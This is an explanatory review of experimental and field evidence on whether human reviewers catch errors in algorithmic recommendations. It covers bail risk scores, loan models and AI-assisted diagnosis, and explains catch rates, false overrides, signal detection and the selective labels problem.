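# Do human reviewers catch algorithmic errors? The experimental and field evidence

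## What counts as catching an algorithm's error?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a computer program assesses a case and a person makes the final decision. Judges work this way when they set bail after seeing a risk score, and so do many loan officers, radiologists, hiring managers and benefits caseworkers. The program may be a simple points system or a modern AI model. Its output on one case, which can be a score, a prediction or a proposed decision, is the recommendation. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and has the power to decide differently. An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation, and discretion is the reviewer's freedom to override.

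*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. From the arrested person's age and criminal history, the tool produces a six-level score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to recommend either release on a signature or cash bail. The judge sees the recommendation at the hearing along with the rest of the case, and accepts or overrides it. The court later learns whether a person released on a signature came back, but if the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what would have happened after release on a signature. This is the selective labels problem,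 in which the outcome is visible only for some decisions.

People expect review to work because reviewers often have private information, meaning facts about the case that the algorithm doesn't have, and because common sense should be enough to stop an absurd output. Many laws rely on this expectation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policy documents that mandate or advise on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

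Green also found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves what they want from it. A reviewer's wider view of the case can both help and hurt their judgement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that a judge can consider remorse or a gang tattoo, which are absent from the recorded data, but that fatigue and the defendant's demeanour, which have little or nothing to do with future behaviour, also affect the judge's prediction.

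### Four outcomes, two rates

Suppose somebody knows the right answer to every case. A reviewed decision can then end in four ways.

| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | Error caught | Error missed |
| Recommendation is correct | Correct output spoiled | Correct output kept |

Arguments for human oversight mostly concern the top row. The bottom row matters just as much for accuracy, and some regulators acknowledge it. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists the risk that reviewers introduce errors "which would not have existed otherwise".

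The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, s, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The algorithm's error rate, e, is the share of its recommendations that are wrong, whether or not the reviewer overrides them.

### The break-even rule

Out of all cases, the reviewer fixes a share c × e and spoils a share s × (1 − e). When the decision is yes or no, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer and overriding a correct one always gives the wrong answer. So:

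accuracy after review = (1 − e) + c × e − s × (1 − e)

Review raises accuracy only if c × e is greater than s × (1 − e), which means that more than half of the overrides have to be right.

An algorithm that is 90% accurate gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and 900 right. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors and overturns 10% of the correct outputs fixes 40 cases and makes 90 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. To break even, the reviewer's catch rate must be nine times the rate at which they overturn correct outputs, because there are nine correct outputs for every wrong one. With an algorithm that is 99% accurate, it must be 99 times that rate. A reviewer who overturns 2% of that algorithm's correct outputs cannot break even, because the catch rate would have to be 198%.

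A study of real reviewers found a result close to the worked example. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right on nine, but the participants' final answers were right only 81.45% of the time. They would have scored 90% by accepting every AI output, so they must have overturned at least 9.5% of the correct ones.

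When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) study an AI method, rather than a human reviewer, that overrides the majority vote of several AI responses to a math question. They count wrong-to-wrong changes separately because these don't affect accuracy. In the break-even rule, c should therefore include only overrides that end in a right answer.

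*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares committees of three unassisted people with an AI model on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The committees were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and wrong where the model was right on 15.5%. Always replacing the model's answer with the committee's would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, from 65.3% to 62.5%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would raise accuracy to 78.0%, but somebody would have to recognise which disagreements to settle in the committee's favour.

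Accuracy also treats all errors alike, and in practice a missed cancer is worse than an unneeded follow-up scan. In the worked example the reviewer does good on balance if the average error caught would have done more than 2.25 times the harm of the average error introduced (90 divided by 40). Reviewers' time has a price as well. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a condition for sending a machine-read entry to a person: the expected loss must fall by more than the review costs. If one review costs k and one error costs L, that amounts to

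c × e − s × (1 − e) > k / L

With a $5 review and a $500 error, review has to raise accuracy by more than one percentage point to be worth paying for.

### Ability and readiness to override

The catch rate and the false override rate tend to move together. A reviewer who decides to override the algorithm more often will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs, without getting any better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on noisy evidence, separates a reviewer's ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs and their willingness to override. Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it in *Systems with Human Monitors* to people who monitor automated alarms in factories, cockpits and power plants, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to people who oversee AI.

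The idea is that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but the amounts vary, so some correct outputs look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides whenever doubt passes a threshold. In the simplest version the doubts form two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong outputs and one for correct outputs. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's ability to discriminate, written d′ ("d-prime"). The threshold, or criterion, is the reviewer's general readiness to override. Both follow from the two rates. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance with 290 participants, uses the standard formulas, which for overrides become:

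d′ = z(c) − z(s)

criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(s)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A high criterion means a reviewer who rarely overrides.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a memory test. Person A recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of new ones. For Person B, the figures are 98% and 50%. A has a higher percentage correct, 84% to B's 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both, and B is more willing to say yes. The table below compares A and B, treated as reviewers of the 90% accurate algorithm, with the reviewer from the worked example. It also shows the best result possible at each level of ability. Figures are for 1,000 cases.

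| Reviewer | d′ | Catch rate | False override rate | Fixed | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.0 | 40% | 10% | 40 | 90 | 85.0% |
| Same ability, best threshold | 1.0 | 5% | 0.4% | 5 | 4 | 90.2% |
| Person A | 2.0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 144 | 84.0% |
| Person B | 2.0 | 98% | 50% | 98 | 450 | 54.8% |
| Same ability as A and B, best threshold | 2.0 | 46% | 2% | 46 | 16 | 93.0% |

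Person B has a very high catch rate but by far the worst accuracy. The reviewer from the worked example has some ability to spot errors, but would do best by overriding only about nine cases in a thousand, for a net gain of less than two. Telling such a reviewer to trust the algorithm more would keep excessive overrides from reducing accuracy, but would achieve little else. For review to add much here, the reviewer needs a better way to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, such as useful information the algorithm lacks.

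Real advice-takers can look better at catching errors than they are for the same reason. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets on topics including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. Mostly they were sticking to their own answer. The pooled figures give a d′ of only about 0.4.

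### Why an override rate alone proves nothing

The override rate, the share of all recommendations that reviewers overrule, is the easiest measure for organisations to produce, because the ICO, the UK regulator, asks them to log overrides with reasons. But reviewers with the same override rate can have very different effects on accuracy. The reviewer in the worked example overrides 13% of cases. Another reviewer with that rate could fix 85 errors and spoil 45 correct recommendations, raising accuracy to 94%, while one who overrode 13% of cases at random would lower it to 79.6%. A low rate may reflect careless acceptance or a very good algorithm. Acceptances are also hard to interpret. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who rejects an applicant with one click because of a low automated score, and a log that recorded only the decision would not distinguish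 that click from considered agreement.

In the Dane County trial, judges who were shown the algorithm's recommendation departed from it in 24.5% of cases. When the researchers withheld the recommendation, judges' decisions still differed from it about 30% of the time (Ben-Michael and colleagues, table of decisions). Much of the 24.5% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between judge and formula, which would have occurred without any review. Neither percentage measures whether the disagreements were wise.

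### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when following it would give better results. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations, for many systems to 2 December 2027.

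In signal detection terms, automation bias puts the threshold for overriding too high and algorithm aversion puts it too low. How high is too high depends on the algorithm's error rate and the reviewer's ability. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.0 and the best possible threshold misses 95 errors out of 100. Someone who looked only at those misses would probably diagnose automation bias, and yet any greater readiness to override would lower accuracy. (It might still be worth it where a missed error is much the costlier kind.)

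These tendencies are also easy to confuse with the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice, both of which a researcher can count. But a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may have reached the same diagnosis unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's initial decision already matches the AI's advice. A study needs a record of that initial decision to show that the recommendation changed anything. People also do not always show either tendency. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), players of a game with computer advice showed neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias.

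### Better than what?

Whether review "works" depends on what it is compared with, and studies use three standards. The first is the human deciding the same cases without the recommendation, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to show reviewers the algorithm's output. The second is the algorithm alone, with every recommendation taking effect unchanged. The break-even rule uses this standard, and *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, in effect uses it too, because it defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The third is complementarity, which requires the reviewer and the algorithm together to do better than either does alone. This is much harder than meeting just one of the first two standards.

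The heart-sound experiment shows how much the verdict on human oversight can depend on the comparison used. After the opening block, Schlicker and colleagues lowered the AI's reliability to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In all three of these blocks, participants with AI were more accurate than the AI alone, so they were catching errors. But they were less accurate than participants who had not yet seen the AI's answer. The oversight therefore succeeded when measured against the AI alone, even though patients would have been better off without the AI.

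The remaining baseline is the status quo before the tool, which agencies usually have in mind when they ask whether a purchase was worthwhile. It can differ a good deal from an experiment's human-only condition. Before the tool arrived, staff may have used a paper checklist or an older score, had more time for each file, or passed hard cases to a colleague. A before-and-after comparison in the field combines the effects of any changes in these practices with the effect of the recommendation.

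## How can researchers tell whether an override was right?

To calculate a catch rate or a false override rate, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong. They knew this in the heart-sound experiment because each recording had an established answer. In a court or a bank, the reviewer's decision often determines whether anyone finds out if the recommendation was wrong.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

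Courts never learn how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Ben-Michael and colleagues report counts from the Dane County bail trial that give an idea of how many outcomes are missing. The counts cover the 948 hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation, and "outcome" means what happens after release on a signature.

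| | Judge releases on signature | Judge requires cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends signature | 543, outcome known | 70, outcome unknown |
| Algorithm recommends cash bail | 162, outcome known | 173, outcome unknown |

The judge overrode the recommendation 232 times. Court records show whether defendants returned to court after the 162 lenient overrides, but not whether those in the 70 harsh overrides would have returned without cash bail. The same gap affects the 173 cases where the judge accepted a recommendation of cash bail, because some of those defendants might have returned without it, which would mean the judge missed an error. Researchers therefore can't calculate either the catch rate or the false override rate from these records alone.

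Lenders also lack outcomes for the applicants they refuse. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small loans. Where the model was stricter than the loan officers, he could check it against repayment data, because the officers had made the loan. Where the model would have lent and the officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check it against. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer sees only the work of the people it hires. In child welfare, the lenient decisions are the ones that leave outcomes unseen, because, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes, outcomes such as placement in foster care are visible only if staff select a case for investigation.

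Released defendants may be a poor guide to how detained ones would have behaved, even when they have the same age, charges and record. If a judge detains one of two men with identical records because the police report describes threats against a witness, the other man is a poor stand-in for him. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring private information of this kind leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results only by assuming, roughly, that among people with the same records the decision is unrelated to the hidden outcome. That assumption is awkward for a study of overrides because it rules out useful private information from the start.

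Researchers can also calculate the best and worst cases without making assumptions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried this with 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They first supposed that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, then that all of them would. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, so a study needs a better design to narrow the range.

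### Planted errors

In the most direct design, researchers use cases whose answers they already know, so no outcomes are missing. They insert wrong recommendations among correct ones and count how often reviewers override each kind. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as how often the algorithm errs.

An experiment with planted errors cannot guarantee that reviewers would behave the same way at work. Planted errors are often far more common than real ones, and this alone can reverse the conclusion about whether review helps. Take the reviewer from the earlier worked example, who catches 40% of errors and overturns 10% of correct outputs. In an experiment where half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, this reviewer fixes 200 cases and spoils 50, so accuracy rises from 50% to 65%. With the 90% accurate algorithm, the same reviewer lowered accuracy to 85%. Careful studies therefore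 report the two rates separately, so that readers can apply them to a realistic error rate. This works only if the reviewer's rates would be the same at work, and people who keep meeting errors may well become more suspicious than they would be there.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If a researcher reverses the output on an easy case, the mistake will stand out, but a working algorithm probably makes many of its mistakes on cases that people find hard too.

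Another worry is that the participants often aren't judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a common set-up in research on crime prediction: members of the public, recruited online, read a short description containing the same facts the algorithm uses, and earn money for accurate predictions. They have no information beyond those facts, so the experiment removes the main advantage that a judge is supposed to have. It also removes the irrelevant details that distract real judges, so it's hard to say in which direction the results are biased. And participants lose at most a small bonus if they get a case wrong, while a judge may have to worry about a victim, an appeal or press coverage.

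### Randomising who sees the recommendation

A field experiment can study real judges and defendants. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Dane County, where a court clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated risk scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. In both groups, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

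Ben-Michael and colleagues use this to solve part of the selective labels problem. Because the assignment was as good as random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would return to court if released on a signature. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, the judge must be requiring cash bail from more of them. Researchers can therefore use the difference in observed decisions to calculate the difference in errors they can't observe.

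The counts that Imai and colleagues published from the trial's interim data show how it works:

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Released on signature, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Released on signature, came back | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |

With the scores, the share of wrong releases was 0.2 percentage points higher. The share of correct releases was 0.6 points lower, so the share of needless cash bail must have been 0.6 points higher. Total errors rose by 0.8 points, far too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

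The calculation relies on two conditions. First, the score must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge announced the score in court and the defendant changed their behaviour as a result. Second, the scores in some cases must not influence the judge's decisions in others. This worries me less than it might in a longer experiment, but a judge who sees the tool's output in alternate cases could start to decide the remaining cases as the tool would.

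 The researchers analysed only each person's first arrest in the period to reduce such carry-over.

Even a perfect trial of this kind, which compares judges who have the recommendation with judges who don't, can't show whether the overrides were right, because nobody can observe how the same judge would have decided the same case under the other condition. The comparison with the algorithm alone is also inexact. In 70 cases the judge required cash bail against the recommendation, and nobody knows how many of those defendants would have missed court if released. The judge's decisions in those cases could have produced anything from 70 fewer errors than the algorithm to 70 more, so the range of possible gaps between judge and algorithm is about 15 percentage points wide. D'Amour explains how combining the two halves of the trial narrows this range, since some outcomes observed in each half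 might be unobserved in the other.

### The comparison at the same release rate

Many courts assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, so over thousands of cases each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Researchers can therefore use the defendants whom lenient judges released to learn about similar people whom strict judges detained.

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second reason concerns her skill at prediction, so researchers can't evaluate her overrides just by comparing how many released defendants get into trouble. Building on earlier work by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others, Angelova and colleagues separate the two reasons by holding the number of releases fixed. They ask how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen which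 defendants to release, while releasing the same share as the judge.

In a hypothetical example, Judge Adams hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 136 (17%) miss court or commit a new offence. To match her release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 people with the lowest risk scores. Adams releases 700 of those people but detains the other 100, and releases 100 people with higher scores instead.

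| Invented example | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score, released by Adams | 700 | 98 (14%) |
| Lower score, detained by Adams | 100 | unknown |
| Higher score, released by Adams | 100 | 38 (38%) |
| Higher score, detained by Adams | 100 | not needed |

The algorithm's misconduct rate depends on the first two rows, and the second is missing. But Judge Brown, who works the same shifts, released all 800 of her lower-score defendants, and 120 of them (15%) got into trouble. Since the two judges receive similar cases, about 120 of Adams's 800 would have got into trouble if all had been released. The algorithm's misconduct rate would therefore have been 15%, compared with Adams's 17%.

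In this example, if 120 of the lower-score group would have got into trouble and 98 of those she released did, then about 22 of the 100 she detained would have. She had some ability to spot risk, because that 22% is higher than the 14% among the lower-score people she released. But 38% of the higher-score people she released in their place got into trouble, so her exceptions led to 16 additional cases of misconduct. Since most of those 100 higher-score people caused no trouble, researchers can use this method to judge her exceptions as a group but not to pick out the bad ones in advance.

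Often no judge releases everyone below the cutoff, so researchers fit a line to the results of the judges they have and extend it to full release. If judges who release 90% of lower-score defendants see 14.2% misconduct, and those who release 95% see 14.6%, a straight line reaches 15% at full release. Angelova and colleagues tested how much their answer depended on this line by extending it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then assuming the best and worst outcomes for the remaining defendants. Their main estimate, that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, fell only to "at least 87%". The study reports shares of judges because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably.

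This approach also avoids assuming, as research comparing judges often does, that a stricter judge is stricter with everybody. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, published in January 2026, gives an example from civil cases in which one judge finds 95% of negligent defendants and 5% of careful ones liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge is stricter overall, finding liability in 59% of cases compared with 51%, but is much more lenient with careful defendants. Studies that treat strictness as a single scale can produce badly wrong results when judges differ mainly in accuracy, as these two do.

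### Faults and cutoffs

A software fault sometimes shows staff the wrong scores, as happened at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. This gives researchers something like a planted-error experiment with real staff and real families. However, they can't choose the errors, and they usually define an error as a departure from the score the software should have displayed, which may itself be wrong about the child.

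The rules for issuing recommendations provide other natural experiments. If a tool recommends release at one score and detention at the next, defendants on either side of the cutoff are similar but receive opposite recommendations. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a setting where only some bail cases carried a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. These designs are good at showing that recommendations change judges' decisions, but they apply mainly to cases near the cutoff and don't show whether the decisions improved.

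### When reviewers want something else

All these methods need a definition of the right answer, and reviewers may not share it. A judge might accept more missed court dates to prevent one violent crime, or release a single parent whom the algorithm rates as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Because a decision reflects more than a prediction, one that looks wrong as a prediction may be right by another standard.

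Researchers can study settings where the law limits which goals a decision-maker may pursue. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crime. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% without the weighting. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so it is unlikely that the others were giving up accuracy for fairness.

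These checks make the objection much weaker, at least for the goals they cover. They can't rule out that a judge was influenced by something that appears in no record, such as sympathy for a particular defendant. In that case the judge has still done worse by the legal standard, but poor prediction may not be the cause.

The record of misconduct can be biased as well. Police never hear of many crimes, and arrests depend partly on where they patrol. An algorithm that predicts arrests can therefore seem accurate about people in heavily policed districts, making a judge who discounts its scores there look wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust missed court dates more, which depend less on policing, so the similar result for that outcome is reassuring.

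Whether an override was right also depends on what detention or bail achieves. Most studies count cash bail as correct if the person would have offended after release on a signature. But some of these people would offend on cash bail too, so it would not prevent their offence. Imai and colleagues try to separate them from people whose offence bail would prevent, which requires stronger assumptions. Overrides in sentencing are even harder to judge, because the law lets judges weigh punishment and deterrence alongside risk, so a judge who departs from a risk score may not be disputing the prediction.

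## Can lay people in experiments spot wrong risk predictions?

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) ran an experiment on risk scores with 554 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In June 2018 the workers predicted whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The cases came from US Department of Justice records of felony arrests between 1990 and 2009. To avoid the selective labels problem, the researchers used only defendants whom courts had released. Of these, 29.8% had missed court or been arrested again.

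The researchers built their own algorithm, which predicted risk from a defendant's age, type of offence, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. It performed about as well as the tools courts use. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random defendant who got into trouble as riskier than a random one who didn't, was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools.

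Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated each one's risk in steps of ten percentage points. The profiles contained the facts the algorithm used, plus race and gender. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the algorithm's forecast.

A forecast of 30% isn't simply right or wrong, since about three in ten such defendants should get into trouble. Green and Chen therefore scored every prediction with a standard formula, the Brier score:

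score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant got into trouble and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 20% scores 0.96 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.36 if not. Participants received $2 plus up to $2 more depending on their scores. Under this scoring rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they believe.

### Better than people alone, worse than the algorithm alone

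Later in 2019, Green and Chen reported a larger experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They ran it in March of that year, with the same pay. 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers each assessed 40 defendants, and 732 workers each estimated the default risk of 40 borrowers. The loans came from the 2015 records of Lending Club, an online lender. The loan group saw the seven facts that the loan algorithm used, such as the borrower's income and credit score and the loan's interest rate.

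The researchers randomly divided participants into six groups. The first had no algorithm, and the second simply saw its forecast. The third started with the forecast filled in as their answer, which they could change. The fourth made their own prediction, then saw the forecast and predicted again. The fifth saw the forecast with an explanation of it. The sixth saw the forecast and learned the true outcome after each prediction. The table gives average scores from both experiments.

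| | Bail, 2018 | Bail, 2019 | Loans, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw its forecast | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who predicted first, then saw it | – | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People who saw it and then learned each outcome | – | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In all three columns, seeing the forecast closed roughly half to two-thirds of the gap between people and the algorithm, but no group matched the algorithm. Filling in the forecast or explaining it made no significant difference compared with just showing it.

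In the 2018 experiment, 64.1% of the participants who saw the forecasts scored lower than the algorithm on their own 25 cases, and 23.7% scored higher. With so few cases, some people would beat the algorithm by luck. Participants departed from the forecast 59% of the time, which on average lowered their accuracy. Of the 156 who described their approach, the ten who followed the algorithm completely had the highest average score (0.81), and the nine who ignored it had the lowest (0.77). These groups are tiny, but in the 2019 experiment, too, groups whose answers matched the forecasts more often scored higher.

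Participants had almost no information beyond what the algorithm had already used. If a defendant with a clean record was forecast as low risk and then missed court, nothing in the profile would have warned anyone. The experiments are therefore a harsh test of whether people can catch errors, but a much fairer test of whether they leave good forecasts alone, which participants mostly did not do.

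Part of the reason is that participants double-counted risk factors. In Green and Chen's 2018 experiment, they tended to raise the forecast for defendants who were young or had more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, although the algorithm had already used these factors.

### Knowing when the algorithm is doing well

A reviewer who can't tell good forecasts from bad ones could still do reasonably well by knowing whether the algorithm is generally more accurate than they are. Participants couldn't judge this either. In 2018, those who felt more confident in their predictions scored slightly lower. Participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no significant relationship to how well it had done on the cases they saw, although its average score on those cases ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants. They did have a fair idea of how heavily they had relied on it.

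Participants in that experiment never learned what happened to the defendants, so they couldn't tell whether the algorithm was performing well. Their failure to rate it accurately is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The 2019 experiment is better evidence because one group saw the outcome after every prediction, and that group's ratings of the algorithm still didn't track its performance.

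Green and Chen also checked whether people relied more on the forecasts that turned out better. They tested this in both settings for each of the five groups with access to the algorithm, and people did so in only one of the ten tests, the loan task with explanations. In three of the bail groups they relied *less* on the better forecasts, and the other six tests showed no significant relationship. Nobody could have done this perfectly, since the outcomes were partly luck, but participants had at least one usable clue. If the forecasts are reliable on average, a forecast of 10% scores 0.91 on average and a forecast of 50% only 0.75, so the forecasts close to zero were the safest to accept.

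### Different responses to black and white defendants

Green and Chen measured how strongly a forecast influenced people by asking how far it moved them from what they would otherwise have predicted:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

The algorithm's influence is the change in people's average prediction for a defendant when they see its forecast, divided by the gap between the forecast and the average prediction of people who didn't see it. If people without the algorithm say 30%, the forecast is 50% and people who see it say 40%, its influence is 0.5. The average influence in 2018 was 0.61.

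When the forecast was lower than participants' own estimates, it influenced them almost equally for black defendants (0.61) and white defendants (0.60). When it was higher, it influenced them more for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also set the risk higher than the forecast in 30% of predictions about black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants. Double counting seems to explain much of this second difference, because black defendants in the data had longer records on average, and race itself had no significant effect on departures from the forecast once the researchers accounted for the other facts. Race did have its own effect on how strongly high forecasts influenced people.

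The 2019 experiment found a larger racial gap in the forecast's influence. Among people who simply saw the forecast, a high forecast had an influence of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Asking people to predict before seeing the forecast reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07. It also reduced the racial gap in average departures from the forecast from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Green and Chen couldn't repeat the analysis for loans because the lender's data didn't include race.

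In 2018, seeing the algorithm's forecasts improved participants' prediction scores for both black and white defendants. It closed 59% of the gap between their scores and the algorithm's for black defendants and 60% for white defendants. But participants who saw the forecasts still wrongly rated 18.3% of the black defendants who did not offend as likely to offend, compared with 9.0% of such white defendants. The algorithm alone also made this error more often for black defendants, so participants were not the only source of the difference.

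### When people and the program disagree

Overrides are easier to count when predictions are yes-or-no. For *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) recruited 103 Americans, about three-quarters of whom said they had served on a jury. Each participant predicted whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and could answer again.

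Participants switched their answer in only 390 of 5,150 cases (7.6%), 340 times towards the program's prediction and 50 times away from it. They were somewhat more willing to switch when the program predicted no new crime. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the program's.

The researchers didn't report a catch rate, but their published totals let us calculate one. The program was wrong about 16 of the 50 defendants, which comes to 1,648 of the 5,150 predictions.

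| | Program wrong (1,648) | Program right (3,502) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant disagreed before seeing its prediction | about 528 (32%) | about 930 (27%) |
| Participant's final answer disagreed | about 419 (25%) | about 749 (21%) |

Participants corrected 419 wrong predictions and made 749 correct ones wrong. They caught about 25% of the wrong predictions and overrode about 21% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.13.

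The table also shows that about a fifth of the disagreements in each column disappeared once people saw the prediction (after subtracting the few switches away from the program), so people gave in to wrong predictions about as often as to correct ones. Their accuracy rose only because the program was usually right when they disagreed with it. People in Berger and colleagues' pooled data were somewhat more selective, rejecting wrong advice more often than correct advice.

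Participants had some sense of which cases were hard to predict. They departed from the program more often when COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that the county's judges use, had given a middling score, which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues took as a sign of difficulty. Such a sense can help a reviewer decide where to look more closely, but it isn't enough to work out the right answer.

### Larger errors

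A reviewer who misses ordinary mistakes might still stop the worst ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this with 292 people, mostly students, from a university subject pool in Zurich. In autumn 2021, participants predicted an American high school student's percentile rank in a national maths test from nine facts about the student, such as family background and favourite subject. They received a fixed 5 Swiss francs, plus up to 15 francs for an accurate prediction.

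Participants chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than two percentiles. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the final prediction. The other 184 could adjust it as much as they liked.

Participants who could adjust the algorithm's recommendations did so 63% of the time. Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not adjust them. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small. More worryingly, participants were slightly less likely to adjust the worst recommendations, which Sele and Chugunova defined as those at least 26 percentiles off.

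| | Smaller errors | Large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share that participants adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average size of an adjustment, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person, though people's adjustments to the model's recommendations were slightly smaller. People who could adjust also reported more confidence in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41), even though their predictions were slightly worse.

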